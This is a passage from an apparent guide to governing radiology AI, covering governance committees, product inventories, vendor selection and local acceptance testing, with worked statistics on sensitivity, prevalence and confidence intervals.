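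The software never analyzed the scans of three of the 35 patients with clots. It detected clots in 21 of the other 32, a sensitivity of 66%, or 60% if the three count as misses. Among the scans it analyzed, it found 7 of 9 clots on those with late arterial timing but only 9 of 16 on those with the later venous timing. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are far too small to be sure. The true sensitivity may also be lower, because the count excludes any clots that both the software and the radiologists missed.

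Despite these gaps, the software may well have helped patients. The share of scans with a reported incidental clot rose to 0.63%, from 0.35% in the same months of 2022, before the hospital had the product. O'Herlihy and colleagues note that radiologists may have looked more carefully once they knew about the software, so the software itself may not account for the whole increase. The routing fault is worrying mainly because it was so hard to notice. When a radiologist gets no alert, the software may have found nothing or may never have received the scan.

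### Patients and prevalence

A product's sensitivity can differ between hospitals because their patients differ, even if the software performs equally well on each kind of case. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran an Aidoc product on 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva without showing the results to the radiologists. Overall sensitivity was 84%, but it was 95.2% for patients with bleeding in several places and 69.2% for those with a single bleed.

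Based on these two figures, the software's sensitivity would be about 90% at a trauma center where 80% of the patients with bleeding had it in several places, and about 74% at a hospital where only 20% did. Patients' age could also affect sensitivity, since the software found just two of eight chronic subdural hematomas, which are slow bleeds over the surface of the brain that are most common in older people.

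Low prevalence made most of the outpatient center's alarms false in the earlier example, and prevalence can also vary within a single hospital. Suppose an emergency department runs a hemorrhage detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10% of its head CTs show bleeding. In 1,000 exams, the software flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and 45 of the 900 scans without bleeding, so 90 of the 135 alarms, or 67%, are correct.

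The department then begins to scan many more people with minor head injuries, and the prevalence falls to 2%. Now 1,000 exams include only 20 bleeds. The software flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 scans without a bleed, so 18 of its 67 alarms (27%) are correct. To get back to 67% with the same sensitivity, it could raise no more than nine false alarms per 1,000 exams, which would require a specificity of just over 99%.

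### Products that held up

Some products do reach that level. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three FDA-cleared hemorrhage detectors, at their vendors' default thresholds, on the same 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital, where 4.5% of patients had bleeding. Two vendors asked to remain anonymous.

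| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Product B | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| First radiologist | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |

Aidoc's product did about as well as the first radiologist, usually a resident, and would probably have been useful. Products A and B each missed more than a third of the bleeds. More than three quarters of Product A's false alarms were on the falx, a normal fold of tissue between the halves of the brain, or on nearby veins. The FDA had cleared all three products, so a hospital could not have used clearance to tell them apart.

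The study has some limits. Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine scans that both the radiologists and all three products had called negative, so bleeds that everyone missed were not counted as misses. They also excluded patients with tumors, which can cause false alarms. And because two vendors are anonymous, nobody can compare their products' results with those in their FDA submissions, so it is unclear whether the products had lost accuracy in Stockholm or had never been very accurate.

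Knowing the local prevalence is not enough, as a comparison with Geneva shows. Aidoc's specificity there was 94.4%, and 73% of its alarms were correct at a prevalence of 15.4%. With the same performance at Stockholm's much lower prevalence, only about 41% would have been correct, half the actual figure. The two hospitals may have used different versions of the software, and the researchers established the correct answers differently, so differences between the hospitals may not explain the gap. Either way, a hospital that relied on the Geneva results could have turned down a product that would have worked well there.

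The largest of these studies in live use is also encouraging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists used a commercial AI product to help read the mammograms of 260,739 of them. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for more tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The results are also averages, which could hide a site where the software did badly. Still, the study is good evidence that imaging AI can remain useful in routine practice across many sites, at least in a system where two radiologists read each mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does.

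### Whether every hospital should repeat the tests

In 2024, five radiology societies, including the ACR, recommended that practices evaluate a model's accuracy on their own patients before introducing it (Brady, Allen and colleagues, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*). But if thousands of facilities each test the same products, they will duplicate much of the work.

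The Geneva study partly supports this objection. Pedrini and colleagues found that the software tended to miss small bleeds, bleeds along certain membranes, and older, less dense ones. Researchers at other hospitals with other makes of scanner had reported similar patterns, and Pedrini and colleagues concluded that the misses came from how the software works, not from the CT equipment. If they are right, a hundred hospitals could each spend months rediscovering the same weaknesses. The work is also slow where disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would have to review about 5,000 head CTs to find 100 bleeds.

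It is not clear who would pay for local checks or who would do them. ACR told the FDA that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that most practices, particularly small and community ones, will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 European interview study, found that most of the physicians interviewed saw themselves as users and did not want to have to verify a product. Many assumed that the hospital or the manufacturer had already done so.

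Facilities could instead share the work. *Misaligned by design*, a 2026 article on generative AI in Nordic primary care, proposes regional centers that would test products independently of their vendors. Existing agencies and research networks would run them. A similar center for radiology could publish a product's accuracy for each make of scanner, so every hospital with a Philips mammography machine could learn of the problem that Blum and colleagues found.

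Awais and Rehman respond to the cost objection by proposing minimum checks that a department without data scientists could manage. Before using a product, the department would compare the product's output with radiologists' readings on a representative set of its own cases. Afterwards it would track the number of alerts, disagreements with radiologists and changes to scanners or protocols. They argue that a department should weigh the cost of these checks against safer use, fewer needless alerts and earlier warning of problems. Their argument is reasonable, but it appears in an opinion article that does not measure the costs or the benefits.

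Harrison.ai's petition suggested the cheaper solution of relying on radiologists to notice when a product's performance changed. The FDA rejected this. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and by the time the physician learns the right answer, the error may already have harmed the patient.

Shared testing would probably be better at finding faults in the product itself, such as missing small bleeds or misreading scans from one make of scanner. A hospital whose scanners and patients resemble those in several good studies could reasonably keep its own accuracy test small, while one with an unusual scanner should do more. Both would still have to check that the right scans reach the software, because shared testing could not have found the routing fault in Dublin, which arose from one hospital's own setup. Counting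 how many eligible scans the software analyzes takes much less work than measuring its accuracy.

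## Setting up oversight, keeping an inventory and choosing products

Under ACR's practice parameter, a facility's AI governance group arranges local checks, decides what to do about the results, and has a say in which AI products the facility buys. Until ACR publishes its accreditation criteria, the parameter is the best available guide to what reviewers may ask for, though they could ask for more or less.

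### The governance group

In the version of the parameter sent to its Council, ACR recommends an interdisciplinary group with at least one diagnostic imaging physician able to lead it. The other members should represent the staff whose jobs AI affects, including medical physicists, IT staff, data scientists, technologists, administrators, and legal or privacy staff. They are likely to notice different problems. For example, a technologist may know that the night shift uses a different head CT protocol, and a lawyer may spot a contract clause that lets the vendor keep patients' images.

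The imaging physician does not have to use the product under review. Much of this person's value is in judging which errors matter. If a detector misses a tiny bleed in a patient who also has a large one, the miss may change nothing, but a missed slow bleed in an older patient could mean the patient goes home untreated.

A request for a new product should come from a qualified end-user, so an administrator who wants a product to save money would need a physician to sponsor the request. The group then oversees the product's selection, local testing, deployment, monitoring, rollback (returning to an earlier version) and retirement. A committee that meets once a month cannot switch off a faulty product immediately, so it has to give someone that authority in advance.

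Many hospitals also have an AI committee for the whole organization. The parameter calls for the radiology group to collaborate with it but does not specify which of them has final authority. According to ReachMD's *Implementing Effective AI Governance in Radiology* (2026), the radiology department at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia reviews imaging AI itself, in steps that correspond to the hospital-wide compliance process, and sends contract and risk decisions up through a single route. This seems a good division of labor, because most members of a hospital-wide committee could not evaluate a hemorrhage detector and few radiologists want to negotiate liability terms.

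Dividing responsibility is harder when the radiologists belong to a private group that contracts with the hospital, as many in the United States do. The hospital may own the software while the radiologists are responsible for the readings. A group that covers six hospitals could face six committees and six versions of the same product. It would need a written agreement with each hospital on who can approve an update or turn the product off.

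### Conflicts of interest

Under the parameter, members should be impartial about the product under review. For example, a product's developer would not take part in discussions about deploying it. In a teaching hospital, the developer may well be a colleague or the head of the department. Brady and colleagues add that radiologists and whole health systems can have commercial ties to companies that sell AI.

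ACR's earlier published draft of the parameter called the physician who requests a product the "clinical champion" and kept that physician off the governance group. The Council's version lets the requester be a member but recommends a safeguard, such as having the requester stay out of the review and the decision on that product.

The draft's rule is stricter but would be hard to follow in a small practice, where the one radiologist who understands AI is probably also the one asking for it. Recusal lets that person contribute to every other decision, but it is a weaker protection because the remaining members still know what their colleague wants and may expect the same courtesy when they make a request.

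A local champion can be useful once the group has approved a product. Brady and colleagues say such champions play a significant role in getting radiologists to adopt AI. However, the champion may be slow to admit that the product is not working, so it would make sense for another physician to lead the periodic reviews.

### Minutes and accepted risks

The draft called only for the group to meet regularly and keep notes. The Council's version calls for minutes that record decisions, any risks the group has accepted, and the conditions for rolling back or retiring a product.

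An accepted risk is a known weakness that the group has decided to tolerate. Suppose a hemorrhage detector does well in local tests but misses most small bleeds along the inside of the skull. The group might still approve it because radiologists read every scan, on the condition that they all learn about the weakness. The minutes would record the reason, the condition and a date to review the decision, so that later committee members could tell whether the group had considered the problem or missed it.

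Some practices may hesitate to record a product's known weaknesses, since the list could be awkward in a lawsuit. According to the parameter, practices and their end-users ultimately bear responsibility and liability for care that involves AI. But without that record, an accreditation reviewer would have little to go on in judging how a group makes decisions. Every product makes errors, so minutes that contain approvals but no reservations would be a bad sign.

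### The inventory

The Council's version lists ten kinds of record for each product. Most of them help to catch a particular kind of failure.

The name and version show whether the facility is running the same software it tested. The start date and environment (the sites and servers involved) help staff match a run of complaints to a change, and can reveal a copy still running after everyone thought it was off. The intended use, kept with the maker's instructions, helps prevent staff from using a product on the wrong patients or for the wrong purpose, such as treating the lack of an alert from triage software as evidence that a scan is normal.

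If the FDA has agreed to a predetermined change control plan, the inventory should identify it so that staff know which updates can arrive without another FDA review. The local test results provide a baseline for later comparisons. The test protocol should be recorded with them, since a sensitivity of 92% on hand-picked cases means much less than 92% on consecutive cases. The rules for routing scans to the software help explain gaps like the one in Dublin.

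A facility can use training logs to find radiologists who are using a product without instruction, such as a temporary doctor or someone who learned only the previous version. Monitoring data can show a gradual loss of accuracy. The inventory should also record how the system logs radiologists' acceptance or rejection of results, because if logging is turned off, nobody can tell how often they disagreed with the product. The contacts matter most when something breaks and the person who set up the product has left.

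The table shows what a complete entry might look like for HeadFlag, an invented triage product, at an invented hospital with two CT scanners.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | HeadFlag 3.2, build 118 |
| Start date and environment | June 8, 2026; emergency department; hospital's own server |
| Intended use | Moves head CTs with possible bleeding up the worklist; patients aged 22 and over; not for diagnosis; alerts stay out of the medical record |
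| Change plan | Covers retraining for new scanner models; vendor gives 30 days' notice |
| Local test | 400 past scans from scanners 1 and 2; 73 of 80 bleeds flagged (91%); 16 false alarms in 320 scans without bleeding (5%); both results within the targets |
| Routing rules | Head CTs without contrast from scanners 1 and 2; patients aged 22 and over |
| Training log | 11 of 12 radiologists complete; no access yet for the twelfth |
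| Monitoring, August | 610 eligible scans, 604 analyzed (99%); 56 alerts, 27 correct |
| Logging | Radiologist marks each alert "agree" or "disagree"; monthly export |
| Contacts | Lead radiologist; IT on-call desk; vendor's support line |

The age limit exists because the FDA generally counts patients up to 21 as pediatric when it regulates devices. A hospital that treats everyone over 18 as an adult could easily use the software on patients outside its intended use.

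Suppose the hospital installs a third scanner in October, and the next monthly report shows that the software analyzed only 430 of 640 eligible scans (67%). The software missed the rest because the routing rules list only scanners 1 and 2. Before adding the new scanner to the rules, the group should test HeadFlag on images from that scanner, since the test record shows that nobody has done so. Under the change plan, the group might also ask the vendor whether a version retrained for the new scanner model is coming.

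A spreadsheet would be enough to inventory a handful of AI products. Keeping it current is harder, so a facility could tie updates to routine steps, for example by requiring an entry before it pays a product's invoice or opens a network connection for it.

### Choosing a product

The parameter calls for practices to have a defined process and criteria for choosing AI, covering clinical, technical and business matters, but it does not supply the criteria. Brady and colleagues give more detail in a list of questions for buyers, starting with what problem the AI is supposed to solve.

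Triage software is meant to shorten the wait for urgent scans to be read. Suppose a hospital performs 6,000 head CTs a year and 4% of them, or 240, show bleeding. A product with 90% sensitivity would flag 216 of these. If radiologists read daytime scans within minutes and a queue builds up only at night, when a third of the patients arrive, the software would speed up the reading of about 72 bleeds a year. At a hypothetical license fee of $40,000, each faster reading would cost about $560. With a specificity of 95%, the software would also move 288 scans without bleeding up the list, sometimes ahead of patients who needed attention sooner. If the hospital hired another night radiologist and the queue disappeared, even a very accurate product would have almost no benefit.

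The license is only part of the cost. Brady and colleagues also mention legal work and training, and ask whether the buyer can estimate and track the return. Many buyers apparently cannot. In a November 2025 poll of 212 people at hospitals, imaging centers and other organizations, the market research firm Black Book found that three in four imaging leaders saw no clear return on their AI spending. The products may still have been useful, because earlier diagnosis may help patients without bringing in money.

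Published studies are most useful when they come from researchers independent of the maker and cover the same version and similar scanners. The Stockholm comparison of three cleared hemorrhage detectors is of limited help to buyers because two of the vendors are anonymous. Buyers can also consult peer institutions that already have the product. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 28% of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI said they always did so.

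A product also has to suit the facility's patients, and Brady and colleagues suggest that a practice can improve the fit by using it on only some of them. Collapsed lungs are more common among hospital inpatients than among all people who have chest X-rays, so a detector limited to inpatients will raise fewer false alarms.

Many products are only for adults. Under the parameter, a practice that treats both adults and children but chooses an adult-only product should document its reasons and a plan for the children. For HeadFlag, the plan might be to mark children's scans "not analyzed" on the worklist and have the emergency department phone about urgent ones. Using an adult product on children is off-label, and a practice that wants to do so should first evaluate the product on children's images. In Pew's survey, 62% of the hospitals with FDA-cleared products used them only in patients aged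 22 and over, and 24% also used them in younger patients.

A product that fits poorly into radiologists' workflow may go unused. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which worry about extra work was one of the main reasons for not planning to buy AI. A buyer can ask to see the product running inside the practice's own PACS or reporting software and count the clicks and logins it adds.

Manufacturers should be able to answer most of the remaining questions. The parameter says they should supply release notes and version numbers and warn customers before installing a new version. It also encourages them to provide summaries of the training and evaluation data, results for different groups of patients, the scope of any change plan, and an explanation when the software rejects a scan. In 2022, only 34% of the hospitals in Pew's survey said they received information about training and validation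 data for all their products, and 23% were not sure whether they did.

Much of this is only encouraged, so a buyer would benefit from putting it in the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree. The contract could require notice of updates and a way to return to the previous version. Corbin (2025), a physician writing for ACR, suggests that practices entering such agreements also plan how they will monitor the AI's effectiveness for their own patient demographics. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, the committee under ARCH-AI sets its evaluation criteria, reviews the vendor's validation data and establishes local testing requirements. Writing the criteria before looking at products makes it harder to adjust them to favor one that somebody already likes.

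### What AI Central offers

AI Central, ACR's searchable directory of imaging AI, is a reasonable place to start looking for products. It also contains the error calculator described earlier. ACR launched the directory in 2018 (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology initiative seeks to improve transparency among AI vendors*). Christoph Wald of ACR described it as a repository of all the FDA-cleared AI in the United States that analyzes images (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*). Users can browse by area, such as breast, chest or pediatric imaging, and by product, vendor or platform (Radiology Business, *ACR offers resources to achieve radiology AI best practices*). A hospital looking for a hemorrhage detector could list candidates in a few minutes instead of searching dozens of company websites.

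According to ACR, its staff take the directory's product information directly from the FDA's 510(k) documents, so the directory has the same gaps as those documents. Through its Transparent-AI program, ACR tries to fill some of these gaps by asking manufacturers for details such as the demographics of the training data and the machine specifications. Participation is free and voluntary (Utano and Hudnall, 2025), and participating manufacturers' products get a badge.

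Eight vendors had joined by November 2023, including Aidoc, GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers. ACR does not appear to have published a more recent total. The badge shows that a company has disclosed information about its product, so a buyer still has to read the disclosure to judge whether the product is good. AI Central focuses on image analysis, which makes it less useful for choosing a language model that drafts reports.

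### How practices govern AI now

Recent surveys suggest that committees have become common but many are still at an early stage. In 2025, 88% of 233 health systems were using AI, while 17% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (2025). Nearly 70% of chief financial officers reported at least some governance. These figures cover all AI in a health system, including billing software, so governance in radiology departments may be more developed.

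Fewer health systems seem to have an AI inventory than an AI committee. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online guide, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. The share with any inventory is presumably higher, because the 10% excludes lists kept by hand. Still, a committee without a reliable list can oversee only the products it knows about.

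Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people, mostly clinicians, about AI in radiology departments in the United States and Britain. They found large differences among the 15 institutions. Some participants did governance work as volunteers, on top of their jobs. One radiologist at an American academic center said they had discovered that the practice had five tools and was "not really tracking quality for any of these". All but one of the American participants were from academic medical centers, which tend to have more money and expertise, so community hospitals may well do worse.

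The best-developed programs are elaborate. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia began with an AI steering committee and an imaging AI committee and now has 10 subcommittees, including ones on technical review, bias and education, according to This Week Health. Northwell Health in New York instead added AI to its existing reviews of new technology, along with a security and ethics group and an executive committee. The University of Washington's radiology department wrote a policy in fall 2024 that describes the process for managing imaging AI and the people involved (Vergara, Kanal and colleagues, 2025, *AI governance*).

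Penn's radiology department has spent nearly seven years building its process, according to healthsystemCIO's *Penn Medicine’s Cook Says You Can’t ‘Set It and Forget It’* (2026). Cook, who works there, says the biggest lesson was to engage people early and respect their time. A facility starting from nothing in 2027 can follow the parameter, so it should need much less than seven years, but probably more than a few months.

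### Sharing the work in a small practice

A practice with four radiologists cannot staff 10 subcommittees. The parameter allows one person to fill several roles, and allows a larger organization, a vendor or a regional collaboration to support some of them.

In such a practice, one radiologist could lead the group and the office manager could keep the inventory and the contracts. The medical physicist who already visits to test the CT scanner could also report protocol changes that might affect the AI. An IT contractor could manage the routing, and a lawyer paid by the hour could review contracts. With three or four products, quarterly meetings might be enough, as long as someone can act between them.

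Impartiality is harder to arrange. If one of the four radiologists requests a product and steps aside from the decision, it falls to three people who work with the requester every day. Two neighboring practices could review each other's requests, which would cost little and bring in someone with no stake in the outcome.

Vendors often offer to do the monitoring. Of the 95 hospitals in Pew's survey that monitored their AI, 16% relied on the vendor and 45% combined the vendor's service with their own. The vendor knows the product best but has a reason to present the results favorably, so a practice should at least check a sample itself. ACR's registry is a more independent option. ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, told Radiology Business that small and rural practices should have the same access to monitoring as large ones. The practice remains responsible for how its radiologists use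 AI, whichever arrangement it chooses.

### How oversight fails

Oversight fails most obviously when the group does not know about a product. Newswire's *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"*, a press release about a late 2025 poll, reports that four in five of the radiologists questioned said their organizations used AI outside formal governance. The release counts commercial products, home-grown tools and public chatbots as "shadow" AI. The figure is a poor measure of how much such use there is, since a radiologist could answer yes because one colleague pastes reports into a chatbot. Still, it suggests that a facility should not assume its inventory is complete.

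A hospital needs several methods to find unlisted tools. Invoices reveal purchases, and the PACS settings show where the hospital sends its images. Neither would reveal a free chatbot or a feature that arrived with a scanner upgrade, so the hospital also has to ask its staff, preferably without the threat of punishment. In 2022, 35% of the hospitals in Pew's survey that used imaging AI did not specify whether their products were FDA-cleared, which may mean that some did not know.

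A committee can also meet on schedule and keep good minutes but still approve every request. This can happen when the hospital has already signed the contract, or when refusing would embarrass a senior colleague. Members may talk people out of weak requests before a vote, so a lack of refusals does not prove that the committee is too lenient. A reviewer could learn more by asking for examples of products that the committee restricted, sent back for more testing or retired. If it has handled 20 requests and has no such example, it is probably not examining them closely.

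The opposite problem is a review so slow that staff give up on it. A radiologist who waits nine months for an approved drafting tool may turn to a public chatbot and paste in patient information that should never leave the hospital. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often slow reviews cause this, and some people would use chatbots even if reviews were fast. But a group could reduce the temptation with little effort by setting a deadline for its decisions and using a shorter review for low-risk tools. It could also tell staff which tools they may use in the meantime.

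## Testing a product on local cases before relying on it

ACR's practice parameter makes qualified end-users responsible for local acceptance testing, which means checking a product on the facility's own scans. For AI that analyzes images, the test scans should come from different makes and models of scanner, follow different protocols and vary in quality. Where relevant, they should include low-dose scans and images that other AI has already altered. The practice should agree on its performance measures before testing starts and adapt them to its patients and types of exam. If the test includes children, the practice should state their ages or age groups.

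ACR added the points about scanners and children's ages after its earlier draft. This was sensible, given how differently one mammography product behaved on Philips machines in Switzerland.

Neither version sets a number of cases or a pass mark. A single standard could hardly suit every product, since missing a tenth of brain bleeds is a different kind of error from misjudging a child's bone age by three months. But a facility could test a detector on 15 scans, choose a target of 70% and still follow the text.

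The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), the professional society for medical physicists, has worked on the procedure in more detail. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, introduce an AAPM task group on quality assurance for AI. They recommend that a facility run the product first on the vendor's reference set of cases, then on its own past cases, and then on live cases before the results can influence decisions. The vendor's cases mainly show whether the software works properly after installation. Mahmood and colleagues expect manufacturers to state the performance a facility should see and how far results may fall short of it.

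### Past scans, silent running and limited release

A facility can test a product on scans from its archive, run it on live scans while hiding the results, or let a few radiologists use it. HeadFlag, the hypothetical hemorrhage detector from the inventory example, shows how these options compare. Its hospital performs about 610 eligible head CTs a month, and about 5% of them, or about 30, show bleeding.

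| | Past scans | Silent running | Release to 3 of 12 radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collect 80 bleeds | Days | Just under 3 months | 10 or 11 months |
| Main costs | Re-reading the scans | Live connection, re-reading | Training, support, possible harm to patients |
| What it can miss | Routing faults, delays, recent changes in scanners or patients | Effects on radiologists' decisions | Rare errors, and bleeds that both the software and the radiologist miss |

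Testing on past scans is usually the place to start. *Deploying Radiology AI That Works, Helps and Endures*, a summary of a framework published in ACR's journal, notes that this lets a hospital build confidence in a product before paying for integration and training. The hospital may not need access to the software. According to *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, some vendors ask for the hospital's images and return the results. This is convenient, but the hospital must trust that the vendor used the version it is selling and sent back every result. The hospital should also withhold the correct answers from the vendor.

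Hospitals that test several products may want a permanent sandbox, a copy of the imaging system with no connection to patient care. The radiology department in Leeds, England, built one with a virtual PACS and uses it to test products on both past and new scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the best approach for AI implementation?*. Many community hospitals could not do this alone. Bibb Allen of ACR told Health Imaging that their IT teams are "maxed out" and that ACR built its AI-LAB software to make such testing easier.

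Silent running, also called shadow mode, can reveal problems that testing on archived cases misses. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether swelling in an infant's kidney comes from a blockage. Its area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 on live cases. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. Because they had developed the model, they could correct for these changes themselves, and the AUC was then between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

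A British evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also began in shadow mode. Radiologists could not see the output, and the researchers reviewed it afterwards to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. With this approach, the software may find a bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient gets no benefit if nobody looks at the output for a month. A hospital should decide before it starts who will check such disagreements and how soon, even though acting on them means the software will affect some patients' care during the trial.

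*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and large differences in how researchers describe and report them.

Releasing the product to a few radiologists is a slow way to measure accuracy, as the table shows, but it is the only one of the three methods that can show how people react to the product. Radiologists may find the alerts distracting or stop looking carefully when there is no alert. Under ACR's parameter, a limited release counts as a form of acceptance testing. However, ACR's advice, as summarized in The ICE Community, is to "run local acceptance testing before deployment". This order seems safer because a hospital that begins with a limited release is using an untested product on patients, even if only a few.

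A product can also be accurate and still bring little benefit. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 lymph node slides. With AI, their average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2% and the time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds. But the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and according to the article, faster slide review does not show that the whole report gets done sooner.

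### The question and the pass marks

A test needs a narrow question. For HeadFlag, the question might be whether version 3.2, at the vendor's default threshold, flags enough bleeds without raising too many false alarms. The test would cover non-contrast head CTs from scanners 1 and 2 in patients aged 22 and over.

The radiologists then have to define "enough" and "too many." Suppose they want the software to flag at least 85% of bleeds and will accept two false alarms for every true one. If 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeds, 85% sensitivity gives about 42 true alarms, so they would accept up to 84 false alarms among the other 950 scans, or just under 9%. They round this down to 8% to leave a small margin.

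*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that the sensitivity of commercial products was about eight percentage points lower in real-world use than in controlled studies. Many products would therefore fail a local test if the pass mark were the sensitivity in the vendor's brochure.

Triage software also has to be fast. An alert that arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan is useless, so the group could require nine out of ten alerts to arrive within five minutes. It would have to check this during silent running, because past scans do not arrive in real time.

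Other products need other measures. For software that outlines organs or tumors, *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI metrics, suggests measures including the Dice coefficient. The coefficient is twice the area shared by the software's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the coefficient is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. For software that estimates bone age, a practice could use the average error in months and the share of children for whom the error was large enough to affect treatment.

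The group should write all this down, including which outputs count as positive, before anyone sees a result. In a study of more than 30,000 screening mammograms, reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), the software sorted exams into risk categories, and one example was a false alarm only if "intermediate" counted as positive along with "elevated". A hospital that decided what counted as positive after seeing the results could choose whichever definition made the product look better.

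If a hospital tries ten thresholds on 400 scans and reports the best one, part of that threshold's success will be luck. A hospital that adjusts a threshold to its own data, as Awais and Rehman suggest, should choose it using one set of scans and measure its performance on another.

### How many cases

Suppose a product flags 45 of 50 bleeds, a sensitivity of 90%. Another 50 bleeds from the same hospital might have given 42 or 48. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty: if the hospital repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it works reasonably well for small samples and for percentages near 100:

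interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of bleeds and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the center is 0.871 and the margin is 0.085, so the interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

| Bleeds flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
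| 73 of 80 (HeadFlag) | 91% | 83% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Including four times as many scans with bleeding only makes the interval around the sensitivity estimate about half as wide. Scans without bleeding don't help measure sensitivity, so a test on 2,000 scans gives only a rough estimate of it if just 20 of them show bleeding.

The pass mark has to take this uncertainty into account. HeadFlag needs to flag 68 of 80 bleeds to reach 85%. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass this test about 95% of the time, but one with a true sensitivity of 80% would also pass about one time in six. The group could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above 85%, which would mean flagging 75 of the 80, but then the product with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass less than one time in five. No pass mark separates the two products well with only 80 bleeds,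 so a hospital that needs to tell them apart has to find more cases.

At a prevalence of 2%, collecting 200 bleeds takes about 10,000 consecutive exams, or more than 16 months at 610 exams a month.

Hospitals therefore usually add known positive cases. The group testing HeadFlag could collect the 80 most recent scans showing a bleed and a random sample of 320 other scans from the same months. It should use only one scan per patient, because people with a bleed often have several follow-up scans, and a product that misses the bleed on one may well miss it on the others.

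This makes it practical to estimate sensitivity but distorts the positive predictive value. In the test, HeadFlag flagged 73 bleeds and raised 16 false alarms, so 82% of its alarms were correct. But 20% of the test scans showed bleeds, compared with about 5% of the hospital's usual scans. At 5%, the formula given earlier yields a positive predictive value of 49%, close to the 27 correct alerts out of 56 that the hospital recorded in August. A radiologist who had heard only the 82% figure would reasonably but mistakenly think the software had become worse.

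The choice of positive cases can also distort the measured sensitivity. A teaching file is full of obvious bleeds that almost any product would find. Searching old reports for the word "hemorrhage" is better, but it finds only the bleeds that a radiologist noticed. The hospital should also leave out any scans it gave the vendor for training, since *ESR Essentials* recommends testing on data that was not used to develop the product.

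The size of these tests varies widely. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at a Swedish hospital said staff had reviewed "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before introducing a product. The guidance on radiotherapy software recommends using as much data as is reasonably achievable, and suggests that sites with few resources work with institutions that have similar equipment. For example, three small practices with the same model of scanner could each contribute 30 cases with bleeds.

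### Settling the correct answers

Someone has to decide which of the 400 scans show bleeding, a decision called the reference standard. Radiologists also miss bleeding, so using the original radiology reports, the most tempting shortcut, can introduce errors.

Suppose the test scans contain 100 bleeds, and the original reports mention 95 of them. The software flags 86 of those 95 and four of the other five, so its true sensitivity is 90%. Measured against the reports, its sensitivity is 86 out of 95, or 91%, but the four bleeds that only the software found count as false alarms. If the software instead flags the same 86 and none of the other five, its true sensitivity falls to 86%, but its sensitivity measured against the reports is still 91%. Using reports as the standard can therefore add false alarms to the results of software that finds bleeds the radiologists missed, and overstate the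 sensitivity of software that misses the same bleeds they did.

Many hospitals would re-read only the scans on which the software and the report disagree. This would catch the four bleeds in the first case but would not help with the five scans in the second, because the software and the report agree that those scans are clear and nobody would look at them again.

A safer method is for two radiologists to read every test scan independently, without seeing the original report or the software's output, and for a third to settle disagreements. At three minutes a scan, 400 scans would take the first two readers a combined 40 hours. A small practice could instead re-read every scan with a reported bleed or a software alarm, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many bleeds the original readers and the software had both missed.

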